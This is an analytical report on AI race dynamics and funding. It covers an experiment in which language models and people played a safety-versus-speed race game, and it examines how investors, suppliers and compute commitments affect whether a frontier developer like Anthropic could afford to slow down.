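In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. They also fitted a statistical predictor to the choices of each model and of the earlier volunteers to see which information best predicted the next move. The table shows the results for six of the models. The seventh, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose Unsafe at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models.

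| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move | Predictive weight of the gap in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

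GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move barely predicted its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did, though its rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as it did for people. The 43 percent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, and it was playing a copy of itself, so both sides did the same thing without needing to respond to each other.

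The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns. The volunteers' games included all eleven, while every game Claude Opus 5 played fell into one of two.

A model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. The team's main comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that is not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In a separate trial, it never chose Unsafe when the prompt presented the game as a technology race, but chose it up to a third of the time when the prompt used other stories for the same game.

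Descriptions of the company's executive had an even larger effect. Changing the executive in the prompt from the most cautious of six types to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model asked to play a cautious chief executive would therefore be cautious mainly because of the prompt, so its choices would be weak evidence of how a real chief executive behaves under pressure.

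Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the groups grew, but group size also changed the payoffs. If every company chose Safe, each earned a third of a point per round in a group of three and lost a fifth of a point in a group of five. The races therefore can't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

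In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the more daring executives, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading or tied (63 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because companies that often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front, a problem that also affects the human data.

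### When a disaster hits everyone

In the race experiment, one player's recklessness never endangers the other, whereas in Gan's model a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three. Other experiments make people share a loss. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, tested 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines with a 20-round public goods game. Some groups played the ordinary game, while others faced random checks. In the basic version of the checks, a group lost everything it had earned so far if it had contributed less than three quarters of its money when a check came.

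People who faced this threat gave 27 percent more, and their giving rose over time, while it fell in the ordinary game. They also matched each other's giving less. Some gave generously whatever the rest of the group did, and other members took advantage of them. Conditional cooperation may therefore be less common when everyone shares the danger. The target could be part of the reason, since a member who cut back in a group that was just reaching it would also risk their own savings.

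Groups may cooperate less when they don't know exactly how much they have to give. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten had to contribute enough poker chips to avoid a loss. When players knew the target was 150, 80 percent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, 40 percent succeeded, and with a range of 140 to 160, none did. Each version had only ten groups, but the drop is large.

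AI developers know little about how much restraint would be enough. A shared danger might lead them to hold back somewhat, but still far too little to be safe.

### How far the race resembles AI development

Players could not stop racing, because even the Safe option moved a company forward at two thirds of full speed. They also could not negotiate or make promises. They saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a lab can keep a new model hidden for months, so copying a rival's restraint was easier for them than it would be for a real developer.

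In the experiment, a lead of half a step was always enough to win. A lead that small is likely to be worth far less in the AI market, and in Gan's model even a year's lead doesn't guarantee the prize. The experiment therefore made falling behind unusually serious, although the prize was only £2. Someone with billions of dollars at stake might think harder about the risks, or might be more afraid of losing.

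Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The recommendation may be sensible, but every volunteer had a rival and played for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. People might have taken just as many risks playing alone to reach a fixed target.

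A volunteer who chose Safe and fell behind also did not have to explain the decision to a board, persuade engineers to stay or raise the money to continue.

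## What a single investor can achieve by withholding money or attaching conditions

Google and Meta can pay for frontier AI out of their other businesses, so an investor who refuses to fund it has little hold over them. Anthropic needs outside funding until it brings in more cash than it spends, and each investor could refuse or attach conditions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *What's rarer than a unicorn?* that Anthropic expects to reach that point by 2028, a target it pushed back earlier this year as computing costs rose.

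### How much money goes missing

Suppose an investor was going to put an amount w into a funding round and stays out, and that other investors make up a fraction m of it. This replacement funding leaves the developer short by only

w(1 − m).

The investor loses the return on all of w, minus whatever the money earns elsewhere. The table shows the result for an investor that withholds $1 billion and would have earned 30 percent more on the shares than on its next best investment.

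| Share of the money that others replace | Developer's shortfall | Investor's loss per dollar of shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $0.30 |
| 50% | $500 million | $0.60 |
| 90% | $100 million | $3 |
| 99% | $10 million | $30 |

If the investor declines, whoever buys the shares instead collects the $300 million profit. An investor who planned to spend that profit on safety research would therefore give up $300 million of research to deprive the developer of perhaps $10 million.

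An investor who stays out can also get lower priority for shares later. Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, bankers told prospective investors that the company would give priority to its existing backers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed*.

Even if other investors replace all the money, they may pay less per share. A company worth $900 billion that raises $65 billion sells 6.74 percent of itself. If one investor's absence lowered its value by 1 percent, the company would have to sell 6.80 percent to raise the same sum. The existing owners would be slightly worse off, but the company could buy just as many chips.

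### Selling shares to somebody else

An investor who sells shares in a company, known as divestment, takes no money from it, because the buyer pays the seller. Divestment can still raise the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for funding it. If many people refuse to own the company, the remaining investors have to hold more of its shares and bear more of its risk. They will do so only at a lower share price, which makes new projects more expensive to finance.

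*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models investors who shun polluting companies. In the model, a polluter cleans up if the boost to its share price is worth more than the cost of reform. With realistic values, no polluter reforms until such investors control more than 20 percent of all funds. At the time, they controlled at most 10 percent.

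Berk and van Binsbergen's later estimate, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), is far less encouraging. They calculated that divestment at its current scale in the United States raises a targeted company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A $10 billion data centre would have to earn an extra $440,000 a year to cover the increase. They argue that divestment would matter only if socially conscious investors made up more than 80 percent of the market.

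A standard model of portfolio choice shows why the effect is so small. If a fraction q of all invested money avoids a group of companies that makes up a fraction f of the market, the extra return those companies must offer is roughly

a × f × q/(1 − q) × (1 − ρ²),

where a is the yearly reward investors want for bearing the risk of the stock market and ρ is the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest. The last term is the part of the risk that investors cannot offset by holding less of something else. Berk and van Binsbergen put q below 2 percent and f at about a quarter, and found the correlation to be very high. With a reward of 6 percent and a correlation of 0.93, both chosen here for illustration, the formula gives 0.4 basis points when q is 2 percent. It gives 5 basis points when q is 20 percent, and 0.8 percentage points when q is 80 percent.

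AI shares might be harder to replace with others. Axios put the part of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent. If the share were that high and the correlation between AI shares and other shares were only 0.7, a boycott by investors holding 2 percent of the market would add 2.5 basis points to AI companies' cost of capital. That is still negligible, and a single investor usually holds much less than 2 percent.

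Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their result against companies that entered or left an index of socially responsible firms. They found that entering or leaving had little effect on share prices or the cost of capital. Other researchers do find that investors' tastes move prices, so this part of the evidence is still disputed.

In *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) add that new buyers partly offset a boycott. When 10 percent of investors sell, the lower price attracts buyers who don't care about pollution, so fewer than 10 percent of companies become clean. They also find that, at the levels of concern for others that experiments suggest, no individual would divest unless the harm were extremely large. Some investors do believe the harm from AI is that large, but they would also have to believe that their own sale reduced the danger. The researchers acknowledge that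 they leave out one benefit of a public campaign, which is that it can change what other people care about. A well-known investor who sold its stake and explained why might have that kind of influence, whatever happened to the share price.

### When banks left coal

The best evidence that withdrawing money can hurt a company comes from lending. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studies banks that promised to limit or end their business with coal companies. These banks had provided about 60 percent of the industry's debt.

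Green and Vallee measured each company's exposure to the policies by looking at which banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed, and how strict those banks later became. Some companies were therefore more exposed than others only because of whom they had borrowed from years earlier. Simply comparing lending before and after the policies could mislead, because banks may find it easiest to drop customers who are already shrinking. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, a company's annual borrowing fell by about 20 percent compared with similar companies in the same country.

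Green and Vallee found no sign that borrowers exposed to bank exit policies replaced the money by turning to new banks or selling more shares, although existing lenders may have taken larger parts of some loans. Exposed owners of coal power plants were also more likely to close them. The working paper estimated that these closures cut emissions by one gigaton, and the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons. In 2020, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian mining company, described its banking relationships as strong. By 2023, he complained that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding."

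Not every exit had this effect. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, a destructive way of mining coal, and found no meaningful change in average lending or mining. They suspect that banks announced the policies to improve their image. Green and Vallee also cite a study of "Operation Choke Point", a US Justice Department campaign that pressured a small number of banks. The borrowers those banks dropped replaced all of the lost credit through new lenders.

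None of these studies is about AI, and frontier developers resemble coal companies in only some respects. Both need enormous amounts of outside capital. But a coal company depends on a few banks that know its business, and a new bank must spend time and money learning it before lending. A developer that sells shares to dozens of funds can more easily find another buyer. The coal companies also lost lenders that supplied most of their credit, which is very different from losing one lender.

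### The queue for Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's funding in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a frontier developer could replace an investor. In April, it was resisting several offers that valued it at about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). Two months earlier, it had raised money at less than half that value. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *‘A pressure cooker ready to explode’* that late in April, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to invest. It was reportedly seeking up to $50 billion.

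On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in Series H funding at a valuation of $965 billion. It named four lead investors, six co-leads, 18 other significant investors and three makers of memory chips. Amazon and other large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the total, so $50 billion was new money. Anthropic didn't publish individual amounts. If the 31 named investors other than Amazon had contributed equal shares of the new money, each would have put in $1.6 billion, or about 3 percent.

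Losing one investor would probably have made no difference. Silicon Canals reported that existing shareholders had asked for more shares than were available, so others were ready to buy any that one investor turned down. NeuronFeed, a less established outlet, reported that some early backers were skipping the round to wait for the stock market listing. If so, Anthropic still raised the full $50 billion without them.

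Demand was also high for the listing itself, in which Anthropic sought up to $64.4 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private sale. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 16 November, three days before trading was due to begin, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. *Anthropic’s $64 billion IPO already six times oversubscribed*, a UA.News article relaying a Reuters report, describes a single-digit multiple as moderate for a sought-after listing. But even if investors wanted only a third of the shares they ordered, demand would have been enough to cover the offering twice.

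Investors may not always be this eager. Other AI infrastructure companies had postponed their listings that autumn as AI shares and bonds fell, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO demand exceeds available shares multiple times*. In a worse market, a developer might struggle to replace even one large backer.

The amount withheld matters too. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that private investment in American AI companies came to $285.9 billion in 2025. An investor who withholds $1.6 billion removes about half a percent of that. The $50 billion that Anthropic raised in May is 17 percent, and the company could not have replaced it as easily if all 31 investors had withdrawn together.

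### What a developer will give up to keep an investor

Green and Vallee cite work by Edmans and colleagues suggesting that investors may achieve more by favoring the better companies in a harmful industry than by avoiding it entirely. Attaching conditions to an investment applies the same idea to a single company.

Suppose an investor will join a funding round only if the developer lets an outside auditor finish testing each model before release. The delay would cost the developer 15 units of profit. The developer refuses if replacing the investor would cost 5 units, but accepts if it would cost 25, because accepting then leaves it 10 units better off than losing the investor.

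Replacing an investor can take time, lower the share price and delay chip orders. Other investors may also have doubts when they hear that a backer has left. In the Series H, buyers were already asking for more shares, so replacing most investors would probably have caused the company almost no difficulty. An auditor's delay would have been far too much for one of those investors to ask for.

A smaller request might still succeed. If it costs the developer 5 to replace an investor, it should agree to anything that costs less than 5, such as showing the investor its safety test results before each release. This would not slow development, but it might give the investor early warning that a model was dangerous. A request that costs the developer nothing is the easiest to get accepted, but it achieves little if the developer would have done it anyway.

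An investor can also pay the developer to make up the difference, which is expensive but does obtain a delay. If accepting the auditor would cost the developer 15 and replacing the investor would cost it 5, it would accept the auditor if the investor offered 11 more than the shares are worth. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend spending money this way, on things nobody else would fund because an ordinary investor would lose money on them.

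The investor has to guess how easily the developer could replace it. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the investor, and the auditor's involvement is worth another 20 because the investor cares about safety. If the investor demands the auditor and the developer refuses, the investor gets nothing. The demand is worthwhile if the investor thinks the developer has more than a one in three chance of accepting. If a refusal also shut the investor out of later rounds worth 10, the chance of acceptance would have to be more than one in two.

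Even an investor that holds back half of its money until the auditor reports may not enforce the condition. If the investor expects the second payment to earn a profit of 10, it has a financial reason to overlook a failed test, and the developer may count on that. An agreement that cancels the payment automatically would be more believable.

The terms also have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has met them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers and their funders to say publicly who has the power to stop a dangerous project. An answer would count only if it included a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stopping power that someone has used or tested. An investor could write its conditions in the same way. A requirement to publish the results of a named test by 1 June would come much closer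 to that standard than "develop AI responsibly", which would fail it.

### The conditions on OpenAI's funding

Large investors have imposed conditions on a frontier developer, though the best-known ones concerned its corporate structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, news reports said investors could ask for their money back if it did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years.

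SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a tighter deadline in 2025. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion but announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as shareholders, and the non-profit kept the power to appoint its board. SoftBank then paid the rest.

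OpenAI had a lot to lose by refusing SoftBank's condition and little by accepting it. It would have struggled to find another $20 billion on similar terms in 2025, and it already wanted a structure that made raising money easier. SoftBank's deadline probably added urgency, but it doesn't account for the whole restructuring. OpenAI also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it gave up an earlier plan to end the non-profit's control.

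SoftBank's condition put half of a very large sum at stake and set a clear deadline. A safety condition could do the same. For example, SoftBank could have tied the same $20 billion to an independent safety audit. But the restructuring served SoftBank's commercial interests because it removed the limit on investors' returns. SoftBank had little to lose by insisting on it, so OpenAI could easily believe that SoftBank would follow through. An investor who demanded a slower pace might reduce its own profits, so the developer would have more reason to doubt that the investor would follow through.

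### Has anyone done this for safety?

One early funder of OpenAI used its money to gain influence over safety. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, promised OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board, which gave him a voice in decisions but no power to stop a project. OpenAI was then a non-profit with few other sources of money on that scale. The same $30 million would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's Series H.

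News coverage of the 2026 rounds mentions no investor who refused to take part, or set conditions, because of safety. The investors known to have stayed out had commercial reasons. Some of Anthropic's early backers were reportedly waiting for the listing, and one investor who studied the listing but placed no order expected 2028 revenue to be about 30 percent below analysts' forecasts. The contracts are confidential, so investors may have negotiated safety terms in private, but undisclosed terms cannot encourage other investors to ask for the same.

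Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that ordinary due diligence, the checks that investors make before they buy, could push developers to be safer. They describe an investor who values a company at

E(X) − λσ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain the return is, and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. If the expected return is 100, the uncertainty is 40 and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth 80. A safety audit that reduced the uncertainty to 20 would raise its value to 90, so the investor should insist on the audit if it costs less than 10.

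This gives even a selfish investor a reason to care about lawsuits, stolen models and products that fail. But as the paper acknowledges, the formula's expected return leaves out harm to everyone else. Due diligence could therefore lead investors to demand better security for a model without giving them a reason to want slower development.

### Voting instead of selling

Shareholders who want a company to change can also vote, and Broccardo and colleagues argue that this works better than selling. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $100 million and prevent $150 million of harm to other people, a net benefit of $50 million. A shareholder who values a dollar of benefit to society at one cent would value that net benefit at $500,000. She would vote for the measure if she owned 0.1 percent of the company, because her share of the cost would be $100,000, but against it if she owned 5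 percent, because her share would be $5 million.

The example shows why small, diversified shareholders can be better judges of a social problem than founders or large investors, who have more to lose. In the published version of the paper, Broccardo and colleagues show that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others. If most are purely selfish, selling shares is more effective than voting, though neither usually produces the best outcome.

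Broccardo and colleagues point out that shareholder engagement through voting may be impossible when a company is privately held or when one person controls a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Anthropic designed a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. This may protect Anthropic's safety mission from investors who want faster development, but it also limits the influence of investors who want the company to slow down.

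Many socially minded investors don't use the influence they have. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) found that socially responsible funds choose companies that already behave well but don't significantly change their behavior, and found little evidence that the funds try to change it through shareholder proposals.

### Owners of several rivals

An investor with shares in only one lab loses when a rival gets ahead, but an investor with shares in all of them may hardly mind. In Gan's model of three racing labs, when one lab delays by a month, part of its expected prize passes to the other two. Someone who owns the same fraction of each lab loses nothing from this transfer.

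That investor also benefits from the greater safety of all three labs. With Gan's numbers, the month of delay lowers the total hazard enough to raise the portfolio's expected value by 2.75 percent. Waiting reduces that value by about 0.08 percent, because only one of the three labs arrives later. The investor gains almost 2.7 percent from a delay that would leave someone who owned only the slower lab no better off. Even an investor with twice as much in the slower lab as in each of its rivals would gain about 2 percent. These figures depend on Gan's assumption that racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and an investor who thought the danger was small would expect to gain much less.

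Several of Anthropic's backers own shares in its competitors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the February funding round announced in Anthropic (2026), invested again in May, and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Fidelity has invested in all three developers too. Nvidia and Microsoft, long OpenAI's most important partner, both agreed to buy Anthropic shares around the time of its listing. They also sell chips or computing power to developers, so they profit when those developers expand.

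A fund that owns shares in several labs still has limited power to slow anyone down. An investment of $1.6 billion buys less than 0.2 percent of a company worth $965 billion. Each lab's executives usually own shares only in that lab, and its directors are supposed to act for that company, even if some of its shareholders would be happy to see a rival win. A fund that persuaded one lab to slow down would also bear the whole cost of persuading it, while every other owner of several labs shared the benefit. Trying to coordinate the labs' plans could breach competition law. The fund also could not influence developers outside its portfolio, who might speed up.

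Developers can also discourage investors from backing their competitors. During OpenAI's 2024 funding round, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had asked investors not to fund several rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. If all of them had complied, fewer investors would now have a financial reason to care about the safety of more than one lab.

Pension funds and other investors that own the whole stock market could lose everything in a catastrophe, including their shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI. But a slowdown would hurt them too. If 40 percent of a fund's shares are tied to AI and a pause lowers their value by 10 percent, the fund loses 4 percent. If the fund believes there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all its investments, the pause would pay for itself by reducing that chance to about 6 percent. If the fund put the original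 chance at 5 percent, the pause would have to reduce it to about 1 percent.

An investor that owned only AI shares would lose the full 10 percent. If the chance of catastrophe started at 10 percent, that investor would break even only if the pause removed the danger completely. The pension fund therefore has a much stronger financial reason to support a pause, but it may have fewer ways to press for one. If it tracks a market index, it must generally hold whatever the index contains, so it cannot threaten to sell.

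## How funders, suppliers and staff make it costly for a developer to slow down

A developer that slows down may disappoint its investors, suppliers, customers and staff all at once. This puts it in a weaker position than a popular developer that one investor refuses to fund, since another investor will usually step in.

Much of what outsiders know about these relationships comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the sums in this one are good evidence. Its warnings are weaker evidence of what is likely to happen, because lawyers have a reason to list every conceivable danger.

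### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Frontier developers book computing power years ahead. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. The contract with Amazon alone is worth at least $110 billion over ten years.

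Anthropic could still avoid some of this spending. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters count of at least $518 billion in computing commitments over a decade. About 80 percent of that, or roughly $414 billion, is in commitments that Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. Some larger totals in the press include contracts that Anthropic could still cancel or has only planned.

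Customers have made no matching commitment. They mostly pay for what they use and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Suppose a smaller developer has revenue running at $20 billion a year and doubling annually, and owes $35 billion for computing over the next 12 months. If growth is steady, its revenue for the year is

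20/ln 2 = $28.9 billion,

which leaves a shortfall of about $6 billion before salaries and other costs. Now suppose it pauses development and its growth stalls for the first six months. It earns $10 billion in that half-year and $12 billion in the next, so the shortfall is about $13 billion. The pause also affects later years, because growth restarts from a lower level. If revenue doubles again in the second year, the developer earns $41 billion instead of $58 billion.

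The developer could recover some of the loss. If it could cancel a fifth of the year's computing, it would save $7 billion, about as much as the stall costs it in the first year. It could also use its research computers to serve customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on customers in the first half of 2026 and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic also said customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. A developer in that position could at first increase its sales by pausing training.

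The extra sales would last only as long as customers still wanted its models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But that figure doesn't measure how many customers would have gone to a rival if Anthropic had released nothing new, and many would presumably have kept using an older Claude.

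Anthropic is much better placed than the developer in the example. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owed for the next 12 months. It then raised about $79 billion from its listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Computing bills alone would not have stopped it from pausing for a few months or even a year.

The contracts become harder to pay over several years. Anthropic would collect about $288 billion by the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate. Its cash and the new money would bring that to about $525 billion, against roughly $450 billion of commitments. Marketing and fees to sales partners would take most of the remaining $75 billion if they kept their present share of revenue. Anthropic could therefore just about survive four years without growth, but not a large fall in sales.

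### Growth that investors have already paid for

At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and other shares still to be issued. That was more than 40 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, so buyers were paying mostly for future growth.

How much a pause would lower a developer's valuation depends on how investors interpret it. Suppose they value the company at a fixed multiple of its expected revenue in three years, and they expect revenue to double every year. If they think a pause will only delay that growth by six months, the company is worth 5.5 percent less at a discount rate of 12 percent. If they conclude that revenue will grow by only 50 percent a year, expected revenue in three years falls from 8 times the present level to 3.4 times, and the company loses 58 percent of its value. A developer that can persuade investors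 its pause is temporary would therefore lose much less of its value.

Anthropic's experience in the autumn of 2026 gives a rough idea of what slower growth can cost a developer. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 to 45 percent, and estimates of its value fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slower growth partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. He also notes that Anthropic's expected value in prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent on the news, though investors already knew about much of the trouble. Other AI shares were falling too, so the whole drop from $2 trillion can't be attributed to slower growth.

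A lower share price matters to a company when it sells more shares or uses them to pay staff, and most of all just before a listing, though it doesn't affect money already raised. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic would have had to tell buyers about any long pause in between, and they might have offered less. This is an inference about its incentives, since nobody has shown that the listing changed a decision about training or release.

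Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful rivals. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

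The warning about safety measures may make restraint easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it would find it hard to claim that a later slowdown had deceived them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic decides when it is confident enough, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken this promise.

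OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing but plans to wait until 2027, so it will have a reason to show investors fast growth for some time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, claim that the need for funds already drives developers to publicise one small improvement after another. They offer no evidence that distinguishes this motive from ordinary competition for customers.

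### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google rent computers to Anthropic, resell its models and each own shares in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The buyers in the $26 billion private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or supply computing power.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, describes as circular the arrangements in which a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer uses the money to buy computing from that company. The investor gains from the sales and from any rise in the developer's value. An ordinary investor would press the developer to spend less on computing, but an investor that sells the computing has little reason to.

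The investments and contracts are on public record, but Grogan's claim that they drive up spending is an inference. The $26 billion from suppliers covers only 3 percent of Anthropic's commitments, so most of the money must come from customers and other investors. Grogan argued in March 2026 that the circular structure was collapsing. Anthropic was then worth $380 billion, and eight months later it opened on the stock market at around $2 trillion. The higher valuation counts against the predicted collapse, but it doesn't disprove circularity, since Grogan thinks circularity inflates valuations.

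A supplier that owns shares in a developer could both lose and gain if the developer paused. As long as Anthropic keeps paying, a fixed contract protects Amazon's computing revenue, which averages at least $11 billion a year. But if Anthropic's value fell by 10 percent, Amazon's shares in it would lose more than $10 billion. Amazon and Google also build their own models, and might win customers if Anthropic slowed down.

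Suppliers are at greater risk if the developer can't pay. In the late 1990s, makers of telecommunications equipment lent customers the money to buy their products, and the loans went bad when the customers failed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper that draws this comparison, estimates that AI chips remain useful for only one to three years. The estimate is disputed because technology companies spread the cost of such equipment over five or six years. If the estimate is right, a supplier that took its chips back after a long pause would have trouble renting them out again.

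Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes, but they could still put pressure on it as its cloud suppliers. Anthropic has warned that large cloud companies might favor their own models when they set prices or allocate computing power. Another supplier, SpaceXAI, is the rival developer previously known as xAI. Anthropic has agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The published accounts of these deals don't describe a supplier using its position to make Anthropic develop faster.

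### The loop between rank and funding

These pressures could reinforce each other. If a developer pauses and its models fall behind, investors may demand better terms. The developer can then afford less computing power, so its next models fall further behind and raising money becomes even more expensive.

Suppose a lab loses 10 percent of its computing power, and every 10 percent lost leads to another 5 percent loss through weaker models and lower funding. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20 percent. In general, if each loss causes a further loss k times as large, the total is

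initial loss/(1 − k).

If k is 0.2, the total is 12.5 percent. If k is 1 or more, the losses never shrink to zero, and even a small setback could push the lab off the frontier.

Nobody has measured k. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a similar cycle, in which finance pays for infrastructure, which makes better AI possible, and expected gains from AI attract more finance. Herrera calls these propositions conceptual rather than empirically validated.

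Higher interest rates would probably have only a small effect. thezvi puts the rate on Anthropic's riskier debt at around 8.5 percent. If the developer in the earlier example borrowed $13 billion at 10.5 percent instead, it would pay an extra $260 million a year, less than 1 percent of its computing bill.

Selling shares could hurt more. If the developer was worth $300 billion and grew steadily, it could cover its $6 billion shortfall by selling a 2 percent stake. If the pause halved its value and the shortfall was $13 billion, it would have to sell 8 percent. The owners would bear the loss, as they would when a single investor stays out, and the developer could still buy its computers. The loop becomes dangerous when the owners refuse to sell at the lower price or investors refuse to buy at any reasonable price.

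Recent history suggests that the loop is not strong enough to make a small setback permanent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell competing models, and none of them has kept the lead for long. If falling behind always led to falling further behind, the order should have settled by now. Despite its weak summer of 2026, Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price than it first proposed. But investors knew that Anthropic was trying to catch up, and they might have been less generous to a company that had fallen behind on purpose and wanted to stay there.

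### Why Anthropic sought money from the Gulf

In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without this capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

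Amodei also described a collective action problem. Anthropic had opposed building the largest AI data centres in the Gulf, but he wrote that it had failed to stop the industry from courting Gulf governments and, as a single company, now had to accept the situation. He thought that investors could gain influence by hinting that they might fund future rounds, and he planned to refuse if they asked for anything beyond a financial return.

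The message is unusually direct evidence that the head of a frontier developer saw funding and competitive rank as linked, and therefore accepted investors he disliked. He was writing to colleagues rather than the public, but he was defending an unpopular decision and so had a reason to make it sound necessary. He objected to who would profit from Anthropic's success, so the message doesn't show that he weakened a safety measure to get the money.

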